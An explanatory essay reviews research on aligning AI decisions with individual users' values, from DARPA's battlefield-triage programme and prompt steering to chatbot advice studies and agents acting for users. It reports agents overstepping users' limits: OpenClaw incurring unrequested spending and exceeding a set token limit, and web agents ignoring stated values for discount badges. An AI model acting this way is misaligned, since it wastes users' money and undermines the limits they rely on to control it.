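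DARPA (2022) introduced the programme with the example of two experienced leaders who face the same battlefield situation and make different decisions. If neither is clearly wrong, better accuracy won't settle the disagreement. Turek (2024), in *DARPA's In the Moment (ITM) Program*, therefore defines trust as a person's willingness to delegate difficult decisions to a system. AI developers usually try to earn trust with low error rates, but the programme looks at whether the system shares the person's characteristics, such as risk tolerance and values.

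### From test answers to a profile

The programme's researchers use the term *decision attributes* for characteristics that lead experts to decide differently. Their most recent evaluation used four.

| Attribute | What a high scorer tends to do |
|---|---|
| Merit focus | Favour casualties who are less to blame for what happened |
| Affiliation focus | Favour casualties with closer ties to the medic's own unit |
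| Personal safety | Put the medic's own safety first when triage is dangerous |
| Search or stay | Look for more casualties instead of continuing to treat the current ones |

A decision attribute describes what a person tends to do, whether or not she would defend doing it, so it is not quite a value. For example, a medic may take cover under fire without believing that her own safety matters more than her patient's life.

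The researchers measure attributes by giving people a series of short, hard choices called probes. *Modeling Human Decision Attributes to Enhance AI Trustworthiness* (Cohn, Bixler and colleagues, 2025) shows a probe with two casualties and five possible courses of action. People who want to save as many lives as possible tend to favour the casualty with the better chance of survival, while others favour the one in the most critical condition. The team turns each person's answers into a distribution, which also shows how often they depart from their usual choice.

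Cohn and colleagues estimated that an accurate profile takes 30 to 50 probes per person. They used about 12 per attribute in one study and six in the next, with statistical smoothing to make up for the missing answers. Both numbers seem very low, given how often people changed their minds about the controversial pairs of kidney patients.

Participants then saw decisions by several anonymous decision-makers and rated how much they trusted each one. They did not know whether a decision-maker was human or AI, or how closely it matched their own profile. They also saw no explanations, so the ratings tested only decision alignment. A system that made the medic's choices for reasons she would reject could have been rated just as highly.

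### Steering a model by prompt

Kitware, a software company, builds AI decision-makers for the programme. Its open-source system ALIGN (Ravichandran, Joy and colleagues, 2025) lets a user pick a language model, an attribute and a high or low level of that attribute. ALIGN then puts a description of the attribute at that level into the system prompt, the instructions a model receives before the question. The model writes out its reasoning and picks one of the listed options. Only the prompt changes, so the same model can decide for a medic who rewards merit and then for one who ignores it.

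The researchers tested ALIGN on 62 triage scenarios covering six attributes, taken from *Language Models are Alignable Decision-Makers* (Hu, Ray and colleagues, 2024). Each option has a label, such as high or low risk aversion, and an answer is correct if its label matches the target. Every scenario counts twice, once for each target. A model given no target gives the same answer both times and is normally right once, so it scores about 50% regardless of which options it tends to choose.

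| Model | No target | With a target, all attributes | With a target, moral merit only |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral 7B | 50% | 75% | 83% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 50% | 66% | 75% |
| Qwen 2.5 32B | 50% | 75% | 67% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 49% | 74% | 67% |

These are fairly small models from 2024, so the figures are a poor guide to current ones. The figures also rest on few questions, with 12 scenarios about moral merit and only three about following protocol, so one answer moves a model's protocol score by 17 points. On the other hand, Hu and colleagues designed the labels to be obvious to people, so getting three quarters of them right is less impressive.

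Hu and colleagues had already developed a method that improved accuracy with even older models. They asked the model each question ten times, five with the high prompt and five with the low one. They then took each option's votes under the prompt that matched the target and subtracted its votes under the other prompt. Suppose the target is high fairness. Under the high prompt, option A gets two votes and option B gets three, so B would win a simple majority. But under the low prompt, B gets all five. B's score is then 3 − 5 = −2 and A's is 2 − 0 = +2, so the program picks A. The subtraction corrects for the model's tendency to pick B whatever the prompt. With this method, the accuracy of Llama 2 13B rose from 76% to 86% on low targets and from 80% to 83% on high ones.

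A later Kitware method, described in *Steerable Pluralism* (2025), uses a formula instead of the language model to make the final choice. The model only scores how strongly each option expresses an attribute, from 0 to 1, and the formula picks the option closest to the user's target. As with the decision matrix for GPT-5.2, people can check the scores behind a decision. Kitware (2025) reports that alignment scores in triage were on average 31% better than an unaligned baseline's.

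But picking the closest option can turn a moderate tendency into a fixed rule. Suppose a medic's target for merit is 0.6, and every case offers one option that scores 0.9 and another that scores 0.2. The system picks the first every time, because it is 0.3 away from her target and the second is 0.4 away. If 0.6 is the average of her own choices in cases like these, she picked the second option about three times in seven. This difference adds up over many patients, as in the kidney exchange.

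### The injured thief

Ravichandran and colleagues demonstrate ALIGN with an example in which a car has injured a thief and a person who tried to stop the thief. With no target set, Mistral 7B treats the thief first because the thief's injuries are more serious. With the target set to high *moral desert* (rewarding good conduct and penalising bad), it treats the other person first because that person has more "moral merit".

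The demonstration shows that the prompt works, but not that a medic's system should make the thief wait longer for help because of a value someone else holds.

There is still a reasonable case for following the medic's values. A system without them relies on defaults that come from its developers and training data. *From Talk to Triage* argues for adapting AI to the domain, the task and the user rather than aligning it with one universal set of values. If two casualties have equally serious injuries, somebody's priorities have to determine who comes first, and an experienced medic's seem at least as good as a software company's.

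That argument works for ties, but the thief's case isn't a tie. Rules also limit what medics' own values may decide. The First Geneva Convention allows only urgent medical reasons to determine the order in which wounded soldiers are treated. A medic who made a badly wounded enemy wait because he had started the fight would break that rule, and so would a system that had learned from her to do the same.

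The accuracy test does not account for such limits, because it rewards a system for reaching any target. One target is low fairness, which Hu and colleagues describe as including favouritism towards friends and people of high social status. A model that shows this favouritism when the prompt calls for it receives a full score.

The kidney exchange algorithm suggests a workable compromise because it used people's priorities only to break ties. A triage system could likewise rank casualties by medical need and apply merit or affiliation only when their injuries are comparable. The thief would then rank first whatever the medic's profile. But someone would have to decide when injuries are comparable, and a broad definition would let the medic's other priorities affect more of the rankings.

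### Trust and delegation among military medics

In an early trial for the programme with 32 medics, doctors, nurses and paramedics, Cohn and colleagues found that closer alignment did not significantly predict trust. They then added injury-severity scores to the scenarios to make the trade-offs clearer, and changed how they built the profiles. In the next study, alignment predicted trust and delegation for one attribute, saving the most lives, but not reliably for the other, the survivors' quality of life. When they rescored the same data with a new method, alignment predicted trust and delegation for both attributes. But they had developed that method because the quality-of-life measure had performed badly, so the new result needed testing on new data.

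McVay, de Visser and colleagues, in *Context-specific Pluralistic AI Alignment in Military Medical Decision Making*, report a larger evaluation with the four attributes in the first table. Their slides do not date the sessions with participants, but the sessions probably took place between April 2025 and the middle of 2026. Aligning a system with several attributes at once was a goal of the programme's second phase, which began in April 2025 (Kitware, *Ethical, Explainable AI in Action*), and the team presented the evaluation at the US military's health research symposium, which closed on 6 August 2026 (USU News, *On the Final Day of MHSRS 2026, USU Research Turns to AI*, 2026).

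The researchers recruited 75 people from the Virginia Air National Guard and the Army's 25th Infantry Division in Hawaii, 52 of them combat medics, and analysed data from 64. They measured each person's attributes, then selected the targets for the AI that were most and least similar to theirs. Participants then rated their trust in three sets of decisions, made by the aligned system, the misaligned system and a baseline.

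Participants trusted a system more if its decisions were closer to their own, but the correlation was only 0.22 for single attributes and 0.23 for combinations. When they had to delegate to either the aligned system or the baseline, they chose the aligned one 85% of the time. This matches the second phase's target, which Kitware describes as an increase from 60%.

### Why 0.22 and 85% are compatible

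A correlation of 0.22 means that alignment accounts for about 5% of the variation in trust (0.22 squared). Some of the rest is probably due to some people tending to give higher ratings than others. The invented ratings below, on a five-point scale, show how this can produce a weak correlation despite a clear preference.

| | Trust in baseline | Trust in aligned system | Forced choice |
|---|---|---|---|
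| Medic 1 | 1.0 | 1.5 | Aligned |
| Medic 2 | 2.0 | 2.5 | Aligned |
| Medic 3 | 3.0 | 3.5 | Aligned |
| Medic 4 | 4.0 | 4.5 | Aligned |

All four medics choose the aligned system, yet the correlation between alignment and trust across the eight ratings is 0.22. Alignment adds only half a point to a medic's trust rating, while the medics' general levels of trust differ by up to three points. A forced choice removes those differences between medics because each medic judges both systems. It also doesn't measure the size of a medic's preference, so a half-point difference counts as much as a three-point one.

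Something similar probably happened in the real study. If the two systems' ratings had varied independently, the aligned system would have come out ahead only a little over 60% of the time with an effect of this size. Comparing the systems directly may also have made participants notice differences that hardly affected their separate ratings.

A forced choice leaves out the option of delegating to neither system. Medic 1 barely trusts the aligned system and might much prefer to treat the casualties herself, but her answer counts in its favour as much as Medic 4's. People sometimes keep a decision for themselves when a study lets them. The 85% therefore shows which system medics prefer if they must have one, while Turek's definition of trust concerns whether they would delegate at all.

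A British trial in October 2025 came closer to testing that. According to Dstl, the UK defence ministry's research laboratory, participants reviewed the decisions of an unseen "medic" and decided whether they trusted it enough to delegate. They learned only afterwards that it was an AI. Dstl's account, *Military medics trial AI for the battlefield* (March 2026), gives no results.

A high rate of delegation would not show that the decisions were good. If people trust systems that decide as they do, a medic who neglects badly wounded strangers may delegate to a system that neglects them too.

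### What a medic loses when a test measures her values

The triage systems use a test that infers users' attributes from their choices, so users never state their values. This spares medics from having to find words for priorities they may never have thought about, and it can reveal tendencies that few would admit to, such as favouring their own unit. McVay and colleagues found that attribute scores predicted behaviour in a less constrained virtual-reality exercise, including the order in which people treated casualties and whom they evacuated. The scores therefore seem to reflect more than how people answer written questions.

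But a score does not show whether the medic endorses the tendency it measures. Suppose she picks soldiers from her own unit in most of the probes. She may believe she owes them more, she may have assumed they would return to duty sooner, or she may be acting from a habit she has been trying to break. The test would give her the same affiliation score in all three cases, and a system set to that score would favour her unit whether or not she thinks it should.

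A medic also cannot attach conditions to her scores. Cohn and colleagues mention that a medic who wants to save as many lives as possible may turn to the most critical patients once enough others are safe. They treat this as one stable attribute expressed differently in different circumstances. The medic could explain the condition in a sentence, but a program would need many probes to find out when she changes priorities. And if she cares about something the researchers didn't include, such as treating children first, no score will reflect it.

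Most of this seems fixable, since the test takes place long before any emergency. The software could show the medic her scores and the choices that produced them, then ask which tendencies she wants the system to follow. Her corrections might make her look better than she is, as with the hiring manager who says he values educational diversity. But she would at least have approved the priorities the system applies in her name, and her superiors could see what she approved.

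### From triage to cyber defence

Kitware describes the programme's second phase as aiming at "human-off-the-loop delegation", in which the AI acts without a person approving each decision. The phase also extends the work beyond medicine to cybersecurity, where a defender has to balance keeping data secret, correct and available. For example, if an intruder gets into a hospital's patient records, shutting down the server protects the patients' privacy but prevents doctors from looking up allergies. Kitware's team is testing automated defenders in simulations of such conflicts, and has added a step that predicts which attributes matter in each situation.

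DARPA now describes the programme as work on aligning "super intelligence" with individual humans, though its basic question about delegation is the same. The results on trust and delegation still come from triage. In August 2026, McVay and colleagues listed cyber defence as one possible direction for future research.

In cybersecurity, it is less obvious that the system should copy the person who delegates. A hospital would probably want one policy on when to shut down its records, whoever is on duty. An analyst's attributes could still be useful as a warning that her decisions are likely to depart from that policy.

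McVay and colleagues also suggest using the system as a patient's advocate, to bring her priorities for treatment and daily life into decisions about her care. The values would then belong to the person who has to live with the result, so the thief's problem would mostly disappear. But a patient would have even more reason than a medic to see and correct her scores.

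## Chatbot advice fitted to a values questionnaire

People who ask a chatbot for personal advice usually haven't taken a test like those given to medics in the triage studies before a system made decisions on their behalf. Many also say nothing about their values. In *Values in the Wild*, Huang, Durmus and colleagues (2025) used a language model to look for values in 308,210 conversations with Anthropic's Claude from one week in February 2025, excluding conversations that were mainly factual. The user stated no value outright in 54.9% of the conversations studied.

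### What chatbots favour by default

The researchers also classified how Claude responded to users' values. Using less strict criteria, they found such values in 64.3% of the conversations. Claude supported the user's values in about two thirds of those, reframed them in 10% and resisted them in 8%. (The paper gives these as shares of all conversations, so its figures are about a third lower.) Claude mostly resisted when someone wanted harmful content. Reframing was typical of conversations about mental health and relationships, where a user might talk about self-improvement and Claude would respond with emotional validation.

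Claude also brought values of its own to certain subjects. "Healthy boundaries" and "mutual respect" came up far more in relationship advice than in other conversations. If the nurse had asked whether to stay near her parents, Claude might well have mentioned boundaries when she had not. The study can't show how often this happened, because it did not record whether the user or Claude raised a value first. Claude models also did the labelling, and the conversations were with versions Anthropic has long since replaced.

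*Growth First, Care Second?* (Chen, Choi and colleagues, 2026) examined which values models favour when they have to choose. It used 5,728 dilemmas from an existing dataset of Reddit posts in four advice forums, such as whether to move to a city or stay in a small town. GPT-4o labelled the main value behind each option, and the researchers grouped the labels into four broad values. GPT-4o, DeepSeek-V3.2-Exp and Gemini 2.5 Flash then picked an option in every dilemma. A value's *winning rate* is the share of dilemmas in which the model picked it over a competing value, averaged over the other three values.

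Exploration and growth had the highest winning rate in all three models, and benevolence and connection had the lowest. The gap was 13 points for GPT-4o, 16 for DeepSeek and 20 for Gemini. In the friendship forum, the gap was more than 30 points for every model.

These gaps don't show that the advice was bad. People who post on a friendship forum are often describing a friendship that has gone wrong, and leaving it may be sensible. Chen and colleagues did not compare the models' choices with what the posters wanted or what human advisers recommended. Still, someone who puts friends and family first has a reason to tell the model so.

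Telling a model which values to express works better for some models and values than for others. In *VALUEFLOW*, Kim, Hyeon and colleagues (2026) prompted ten models to answer as a person who strongly or slightly holds or rejects a value. Grok-4 and Gemini 2.5 Flash shifted a lot in both directions. Phi-4 and Claude Sonnet 4 shifted much less, especially when told to reject a value like benevolence. Answers barely shifted on conformity in either direction.

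Prompting for several values at once, as a value profile requires, proved harder. When a prompt set five values at different strengths, the strongest one largely determined the answer. Values the model was supposed to reject weakened but mostly did not reverse. If the nurse's profile put care for family first, security second and achievement last, such a model's answers might reflect mainly care for family and lose much of the rest of the profile.

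### Choosing the next question

Long questionnaires also tire people, who then answer carelessly. In *VISTA* (October 2026), Xu, Adams and colleagues try to solve both problems with a system that uses only a few survey questions and keeps the resulting profile out of the prompt. Xu did the work as an intern at Kitware, which developed the ALIGN triage system.

VISTA turns a user's answers into 32 numbers, each with a margin of uncertainty. It has learned from thousands of other people's answers which ones tend to go together, so an answer about religion also changes its estimate of what the user thinks about immigration. The developers did not assign a meaning to any of the numbers.

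To choose the next question, the program draws 64 profiles that would fit the answers so far. It looks for a question that these possible users would answer differently, and whose answer would help to predict their other answers. A simplified version with yes-or-no questions shows the principle. The expected information from a question is

$$G = H(\bar{p}) - \sum_k w_k\,H(p_k)$$

where $w_k$ is the probability that the user has profile $k$, $p_k$ is the chance that someone with this profile says yes, and $\bar{p}$ is the overall chance of a yes. $H$ measures the uncertainty of an answer in bits. It is 1 when yes and no are equally likely and 0 when the answer is certain.

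Suppose the user is equally likely to be traditional or secular. With invented percentages, two questions compare like this:

| Statement | Traditional people who agree | Secular people who agree | Information at the start | Information after she agrees that religion is important |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Religion is important in my life | 90% | 10% | 0.53 | Already asked |
| New technology makes life better | 40% | 60% | 0.03 | 0.01 |

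The program asks about religion first. If she agrees, she is 90% likely to be traditional, and the technology question now offers only 0.01 bits, about 2% of what the religion question offered. VISTA stops when the best remaining question offers less than a set fraction of the information the user's first question offered. With a threshold of 5%, it would stop here.

A second network then converts the 32 numbers into a *steering vector*, a list of numbers that the system adds to the language model's internal activity at one layer while the model processes text. The system uses the same model for every user and changes only the vector.

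### What eight questions achieve

Xu and colleagues tested the system on 848 American and British respondents to the World Values Survey, none of whom were in its training data. It stopped after 8.1 of 131 questions on average. Those answers produced about 94% of the improvement that a person's full set of answers would have produced. A standard adaptive questionnaire, which places each person on a single scale, achieved at most 42%.

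The improvement was small, however. Given a person's full set of answers, the steered model, Llama 3 8B, correctly predicted 64.9% of that person's answers to other questions, compared with 63.3% when given an average person's profile. On questions that divided the population, the figures were 55.5% and 51.9%. Putting the person's answers in the prompt did slightly worse than steering overall (62.3%) and about as well on the divisive questions.

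A program that always gave the most common answer would have been right 73% of the time, more often than any of these. VISTA's value model, which predicts answers directly from the 32 numbers, reached 78.9%. The profile therefore contained a lot of information that the language model did not use. Similarly, GPT-5.2 acknowledged patients' values but did not change its advice much.

Llama 3 8B is a small model from 2024, and a newer one may make better use of a profile. Steering helped most for people who disagreed with the majority. For them, the steered model was right 40.7% of the time, compared with 16.3% for the model that had their answers in its prompt. On a second survey, steering raised accuracy on minority views by 11 points but lowered it on majority views by nearly 4.

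The second survey also let the researchers test written opinions. When the prompt contained a person's general beliefs about the world, 78% of the model's texts repeated them, whatever the topic. One respondent thought that providing retirement income was not the government's job. Prompting produced a text that supported a more active government and included the claim that what happens in life "is not always meant to happen". Steering produced a text stating that the government had "no business being involved in retirement income". This example favours steering because the researchers drew it from cases where steering had worked. Over all the texts, using a person's own profile instead of an average one improved agreement with their actual view by only 1.2 points.

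All of these tests compare survey answers with other survey answers or with opinions on survey topics. Xu and colleagues say it is unclear whether such a profile would steer a model well on concrete dilemmas, and they cite evidence that general moral values predict everyday behaviour less well than values specific to the situation. A user would also have trouble noticing a mistake in 32 unlabelled numbers, whereas she can read a values card and object to a line in it.

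### Three advisers for every dilemma

*Right Advice, Wrong Reasons* (Park, Varadarajan and colleagues, November 2026) reports an experiment on whether people prefer advice that fits their questionnaire scores. The 121 participants, recruited in the United States and Britain, filled in the 21-item portrait questionnaire and then read eight concrete dilemmas, each of which set two of Schwartz's values against each other. The researchers treated the option that served a participant's higher-scoring value as the decision her values favoured.

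In one dilemma, a burned-out employee has to choose between preparing for an important presentation on Monday and going to the 30th birthday party of a best friend, Maya, who is anxious about it. For a participant who scored higher on benevolence than on achievement, the three advisers replied roughly as follows.

| Adviser | Recommendation | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Fully aligned | Go to the party | Maya needs a close friend beside her |
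| Decision only | Go to the party | Keeping a demanding commitment builds your reputation |
| Reasons only | Stay home and prepare | You would be too worn out to be warm, and can give her real attention later |

For someone who scored higher on achievement, the fully aligned adviser recommended staying at home to do well on Monday. The advisers were named after colours, and each kept the same role throughout for any given participant. GPT-5.5 wrote the replies, and human readers checked that they could tell which option and which value each reply supported.

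After each dilemma, participants said which adviser they would want to ask if they faced a similar decision. They picked the reasons-only adviser 40% of the time, the fully aligned one 31% and the decision-only one 29%. The reasons-only adviser's lead over each of the others was statistically significant, but the difference between the other two was not.

Surprisingly, the most popular adviser recommended the option that people's values supposedly counted against. Park and colleagues suggest that people may seek advice partly to consider alternatives, and that the reasons-only adviser acted like a devil's advocate who shared their values. They acknowledge that they can't establish this, because they recorded which adviser people picked but not how they reached their decisions.

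### Whether the questionnaire misjudged people

A less interesting explanation is that the questionnaire often mispredicted people's decisions. Participants were not asked what they would do. Suppose a woman scores higher on benevolence but would stay at home and prepare. Only the "reasons only" adviser recommends her choice, and it does so for reasons she accepts, so for her it is the fully aligned adviser.

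The observed percentages could arise even if people paid no attention to the reasons. This could happen if everyone picks an adviser that recommends what they would do anyway, choosing at random if two of them do, and the questionnaire is wrong about 40% of decisions.

| | Fully aligned | Decision only | Reasons only |
|---|---|---|---|
| Questionnaire right (60% of cases) | 30% | 30% | 0% |
| Questionnaire wrong (40% of cases) | 0% | 0% | 40% |
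| Predicted total | 30% | 30% | 40% |
| Observed | 31% | 29% | 40% |

The fit is less impressive than it looks, because the 40% error rate was chosen to match the result for the reasons-only adviser. But the even split between the fully aligned and decision-only advisers is a real prediction. Both recommended the same thing, so if shared reasons mattered much, the fully aligned adviser should have clearly beaten the decision-only one.

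The table also shows that 60% of choices went to advisers that recommended the option people's values favoured. The reasons-only adviser came first partly because it was the only one that recommended the other option.

An error rate of 40% is plausible. Guessing would be wrong half the time, and the questionnaire measures most values with just two ratings. The dilemmas also contain details that a general value score doesn't reflect. In one, a finance executive with two children, one about to start college, must quit immediately to accept an art residency, losing a bonus and risking the family's insurance. Someone who ranks self-direction above security could still choose to keep the job.

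The preference for the reasons-only adviser was stronger in the dilemmas that set concern for others against personal success. Because 107 of the 121 participants scored higher on concern for others, the reasons-only adviser usually recommended the self-interested option in these dilemmas and gave caring reasons for it. The stronger preference would make sense if people had described themselves as more selfless than they are, so that the questionnaire misjudged them. But some may have liked having a respectable excuse, like the Frisian homeowner who wrote about the landscape, and others may have found the advice good. In another dilemma, a pianist's friend Sarah pays other performers at her charity events but expects the pianist to play for free. The reasons-only adviser would usually have recommended asking for a fee before resentment damaged the friendship.

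Participants' explanations give little support to the devil's-advocate reading. Of 95 people who explained their overall favourite, 31 said it matched their own thinking, values or choices, including ten who favoured the reasons-only adviser. The five most common explanations did not include an adviser having offered an alternative. The closest was that the adviser seemed balanced or fair, and 11 of the 18 people who gave that explanation favoured the decision-only adviser.

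Participants may have cared about reasons but hardly noticed that they differed. When readers who were checking the materials compared two replies with the same recommendation, they rated the difference between the reasons at only 3.0 out of 5. This counts against concluding that reasons don't matter, but it is also a problem for the devil's-advocate reading, which depends on people noticing that an adviser shares their values.

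Misjudged decisions seem at least as likely an explanation as a wish for alternatives. A fourth adviser, which recommended the other option for reasons the participant did not share, would have helped to tell these explanations apart. People who want alternatives grounded in their own values should prefer the reasons-only adviser to this one, while people who just want an adviser that agrees with their decision should like the two about equally. The researchers had such a reply for every dilemma, but they showed each participant only three of the four replies.

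Asking participants for their own decision before they saw any advice would be an even more direct test. The readers who checked the materials said what they would do and filled in the questionnaire, but Park and colleagues do not report how often their decisions agreed with their questionnaire answers. A chatbot could also ask users what they would decide before it gives advice. If a user is leaning towards an option that conflicts with her profile, the system should find out why before it treats the profile as a guide to what she wants.

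### From asking advice to letting the adviser act

In the last part of the experiment, participants chose advisers for new tasks. Six of these were situations such as apologising to a friend, dividing $1,000 between charities or screening job applicants. For each, participants said which adviser, if any, they would consult and which, if any, they would let act for them. They also read messages from five friends who wanted advice, and chose whether to write each reply themselves or let an adviser draft one they could edit.

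| Role | Declined all advisers | Lead of fully aligned over reasons only, in points |
|---|---|---|
| Asking, after reading the replies | Not an option | −8 |
| Consulting on a new task | 12% | +7 |
| Drafting a reply to a friend | 27% | +9 |
| Acting for the participant | 38% | +2 |

The leads in the last column leave out choices to decline. None of the leads for the new tasks is statistically significant on its own, but across those tasks combined, choices shifted 13 points towards the fully aligned adviser compared with the first part, and that shift is statistically significant.

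Park and colleagues suggest that people may pay more attention to an adviser's decisions when the adviser would make them on people's behalf, though they say the design can't isolate the effect of autonomy. The table gives a reason to doubt that autonomy explains the shift. Consulting an adviser gives it no more control than asking it for advice, yet the lead moved from −8 to +7 between the two. The lead was smallest when the adviser would act on its decisions.

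Several other things changed at the same point. In the first part, participants compared three replies to each dilemma, but for the new tasks they saw no replies and had to rely on their impressions. They could open a recap of what each adviser had decided earlier, which may have drawn attention away from the reasons. They could also decline, so people who distrusted all three advisers no longer affected the comparison.

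If the questionnaire was wrong about many decisions, that could also explain the shift. Under the assumptions in the earlier table, the fully aligned adviser would have recommended a participant's own choice in 60% of the dilemmas and the reasons-only adviser in 40%. The fully aligned adviser would then be the safer pick for a task where nobody can see the advice. But by the same logic, the decision-only adviser should also have beaten the reasons-only one, and it led by only one point.

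The results on declining are stronger, at least for consulting and acting, because the same people answered both questions about the same six tasks. They turned down every adviser 26 percentage points more often when the adviser would act than when they would only consult it (95% confidence interval 20 to 32). However, the two questions appeared on the same screen, which may have encouraged people to answer them differently, and the choices had no real consequences. Drafting is harder to compare because it involved different tasks and people's alternative was to write the message themselves.

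Matching an adviser to a participant's values made no visible difference to whether the participant would let it act. Among those who chose an adviser to act, about a third chose each of the three. This result could not have appeared among the medics, who had to choose between triage systems.

People with clearer priorities were also more reluctant to use the advisers for some roles. Park and colleagues divided participants into thirds by how far apart they had scored the competing values. People in the third with the largest differences declined to let an adviser draft their message 41% of the time, compared with 16% in the third with the smallest differences. The pattern was weaker for consulting, and there was no clear pattern for acting. The analysis was exploratory, but it suggests that people whose values are easiest to read from a questionnaire may be among the least interested in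 having a chatbot write for them.

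## Agents that act for users and the limits users set on them

Someone who asks a chatbot for advice sees the answer before anything happens and can ignore it, but an agent books the flight or sends the email before its user finds out. She therefore has to say what matters to her before she has seen any options. Much of this will concern how the agent does the job, which doesn't come up when a system only gives advice. It includes what the agent may spend, which of her accounts it may open, and whether it should check with her before it writes to her boss.

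### Telling a web agent what the user values

A web agent clicks, types and scrolls through websites for its user. In *The Behavioral Fabric of LLM-Powered GUI Agents*, Gebreegziabher, Yoo and colleagues (2026) tested how such agents behave when they are told one of the user's priorities. The researchers copied six websites, including Amazon, Airbnb and Google Flights, and gave the agents 14 tasks on the copies, such as buying milk or renting a car. The user was always "Sarah", aged 30. Some prompts named a value she held, such as frugality, tradition or universalism. Others named a more concrete preference, such as cost savings, vegan products or luxury, and the rest gave only the task. Four agents, using GPT-4o, Claude Opus 4, DeepSeek-V3.1 and OpenAI's Operator, produced 427 usable runs.

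Agents given a value usually began by working out what it might mean on the page. One agent given the value of tradition, for example, read café descriptions to find places that were family-owned or long-established. Agents given a preference tended to go straight to a matching search term or filter. Agents given neither took the fewest steps and mostly chose something cheap or highly rated.

The researchers describe the runs with preferences as shorter than the runs with values. On pages without promotions, this was true of Claude (4.6 steps against 6.4) and GPT-4o (5.1 against 5.9), but the other two agents took slightly more steps with a preference. The contrast may be small because both kinds of prompt told the agent that Sarah "values" something and then defined it. The experiment therefore did not test a plain instruction like "sort by price".

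### Buying headphones three ways

The headphones task shows the differences most clearly.

| What the prompt said about Sarah | What the agent did | What it chose |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | Took few steps and relied on price or ratings | A pair cheaper than about 90% of those on offer, on average |
| She values cost savings | GPT-4o searched for "discount headphones" and applied a price filter | A pair from the filtered results |
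| She values frugality | Took the first pair with a discount badge | In one log, a pair reduced from $107.99 to $89.99 |

In the frugality runs, agents picked the discounted pair even when comparable pairs without a badge cost less. An agent told nothing about Sarah may therefore have saved her more money than one told she was frugal. The comparison is rough because there were probably only about four headphone runs without a value or preference.

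Badges also interfered with other values. Some agents talked about the environment and then bought whatever had the bigger discount. GPT-4o's runs with values shortened from 5.9 steps to 2.6 when the page had promotions. Only six of the 14 tasks had promotions, so differences between the tasks may explain part of the drop, but the drop remained when the researchers controlled for task type.

Agents sometimes failed to act on a value even without a badge. One planned to find a traditional café, then filtered for more than four stars and took the first result. Runs that followed the stated value averaged 1.8 more steps than runs that went against it. Based on the paper's test statistic, though, whether a run followed the value explains only about 3% of the variation in the number of steps.

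Newer models have replaced all four and may be harder to distract. But an agent's defaults still matter to users who don't share them. Someone who would pay more for shoes that last has to say so, or an agent like these will probably buy her a cheap pair.

### What OpenClaw's users wrote about

A spending limit of $60 would have ruled out the $89.99 headphones however the agent interpreted frugality. Users of OpenClaw, an open-source agent that runs on a person's own computer and takes instructions through chat apps, often write about such limits. *Value-Sensitive Delegation in Everyday AI Agent Use* (Ma, Yang and colleagues, September 2026) analyzes 73,093 Reddit posts and comments by people describing their own experience with OpenClaw.

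The researchers started with the list of values in value sensitive design and added nine that suit agents, such as affordability and meaningful human control. The language model GPT-5 mini labeled each post with one value, the part of the agent it concerned, whether the value was met and, where the post allowed, a consequence for the user. Autonomy and dependability were the most common values, each in about 20% of posts, followed by affordability at 14%.

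Ma and colleagues sorted the 21 values into six groups. In four of them, which hold about half the posts, the values clustered around conditions users set for a *run*, one stretch of delegated work. Among posts about affordability and sensible use of resources, 54% concerned what a run consumed, compared with 13% of all posts. Among posts about privacy and security, 47% concerned what the agent could reach, compared with 8% overall. Posts about keeping the agent under review focused on what it recorded and when it had to ask. The fourth group was about who could use the agent, and 45% of its posts concerned installing it and setting it up, compared with 12% overall. In the other two groups, autonomy and dependability, people wrote most about the underlying language model.

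Whether a value was met depended heavily on the consequence that the post described.

| What the post described | Posts | Value met |
|---|---|---|
| Time saved or lost | 5,332 | 76.1% |
| Getting the task done | 18,646 | 67.7% |
| Resource costs | 6,955 | 34.7% |
| The work of supervising the agent | 1,914 | 29.4% |
| Risk | 1,026 | 10.7% |

Users who complained about cost often objected to spending that nobody had asked for. One user found that the agent had been running an expensive model 48 times a day just to check whether anything was scheduled. Most complaints about risk concerned access the user had granted that had not yet led to harm. Another user pointed out that the default settings let anyone who found the computer's address control the agent.

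Posts about supervision help explain when oversight is a burden. A rule set in advance, such as "nothing sends without a human", requires one decision at a predictable point, and users can read a log when they have time. But an approval request in the middle of a run stops the work until the user answers. Users complained about being asked to approve steps they had already approved, and one user's approval windows never appeared because the agent was running on a machine without a screen.

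### How far to trust the percentages

The researchers checked GPT-5 mini's labels on 400 posts, which they had also used to develop the categories. Six people reviewed the labels in pairs. They could see the model's labels as they worked, and a blank box counted as agreement, which made it easy to agree. They accepted 94% of the value labels and 96% of the consequence labels. But when every category counted equally, the F1 score was only 0.64 for values and 0.60 for consequences, so the model was much less reliable on rare categories such as risk, which appeared in about 2% of the posts that described a consequence.

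Some of the patterns follow partly from how the categories are defined. A post about a large bill will almost automatically get affordability as its value and resource use as the part of the agent concerned, which helps explain why the two go together. The risk category covers harm that users experienced or expected, and a post about such harm will nearly always describe a value that was not met. The 10.7% is therefore a poor measure of how well OpenClaw handles risk. The 67.7% for getting the task done is more informative because that category includes both successes and failures.

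The posts date from the first few months of a new and fairly technical product, so the people who wrote them were early adopters. Users chose what to post about, and those whose bills were about what they expected had little reason to mention them. Ma and colleagues also could not tell how many posts came from the same person. For these reasons, the figures do not mean that two thirds of users were unhappy with the cost.

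The posts are better evidence of what people want to control than of how often they succeed in controlling it. They also do not show that better limits would have prevented the problems. The researchers acknowledge this limitation for the default settings.

### Whether a budget says more than "frugality"

A limit has an advantage over the name of a value because the agent does not have to interpret it and ordinary software can enforce it. A program can compare a price of $89.99 with a limit of $60 and refuse the payment, however persuasive the discount badge was. The patient's rule against any treatment with a slow recovery works similarly.

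However, the limit needs to be enforced. One OpenClaw user set an alert for messages that used more than 40,000 tokens, the chunks of text that providers charge for, and told the agent to cut back at that point, but messages still went above 100,000. Ma and colleagues recommend a ceiling that the agent cannot exceed, narrow access by default, and lasting approvals so that the agent does not ask again about the same step. They also suggest letting users write their own test of whether a task is finished.

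A limit, though, captures only part of what someone values. Sarah might set $60 because she dislikes waste, because money is tight this month or because she doesn't trust the agent with more. These reasons would lead to different purchases below $60 and different limits next month. *Towards Automating Data Access Permissions in AI Agents* (2025) reports that people became less willing to grant permissions after an agent made mistakes. Their values had presumably not changed, so the permissions they granted also reflected how competent they thought the agent was.

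Generous permissions are just as easy to misread. According to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026), a quarter of interactive sessions with its programming agent started with permission checks switched off. Most of those users surely did not want the agent to delete their work, and many were probably just tired of the prompts.

Software practitioners interviewed for *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026) also cared whether an action matched what they wanted and whether they could undo it. The paper recommends keeping what an agent may do separate from what the user asked it to do, so that permission to use a credit card, for example, is not treated as a request to spend money.

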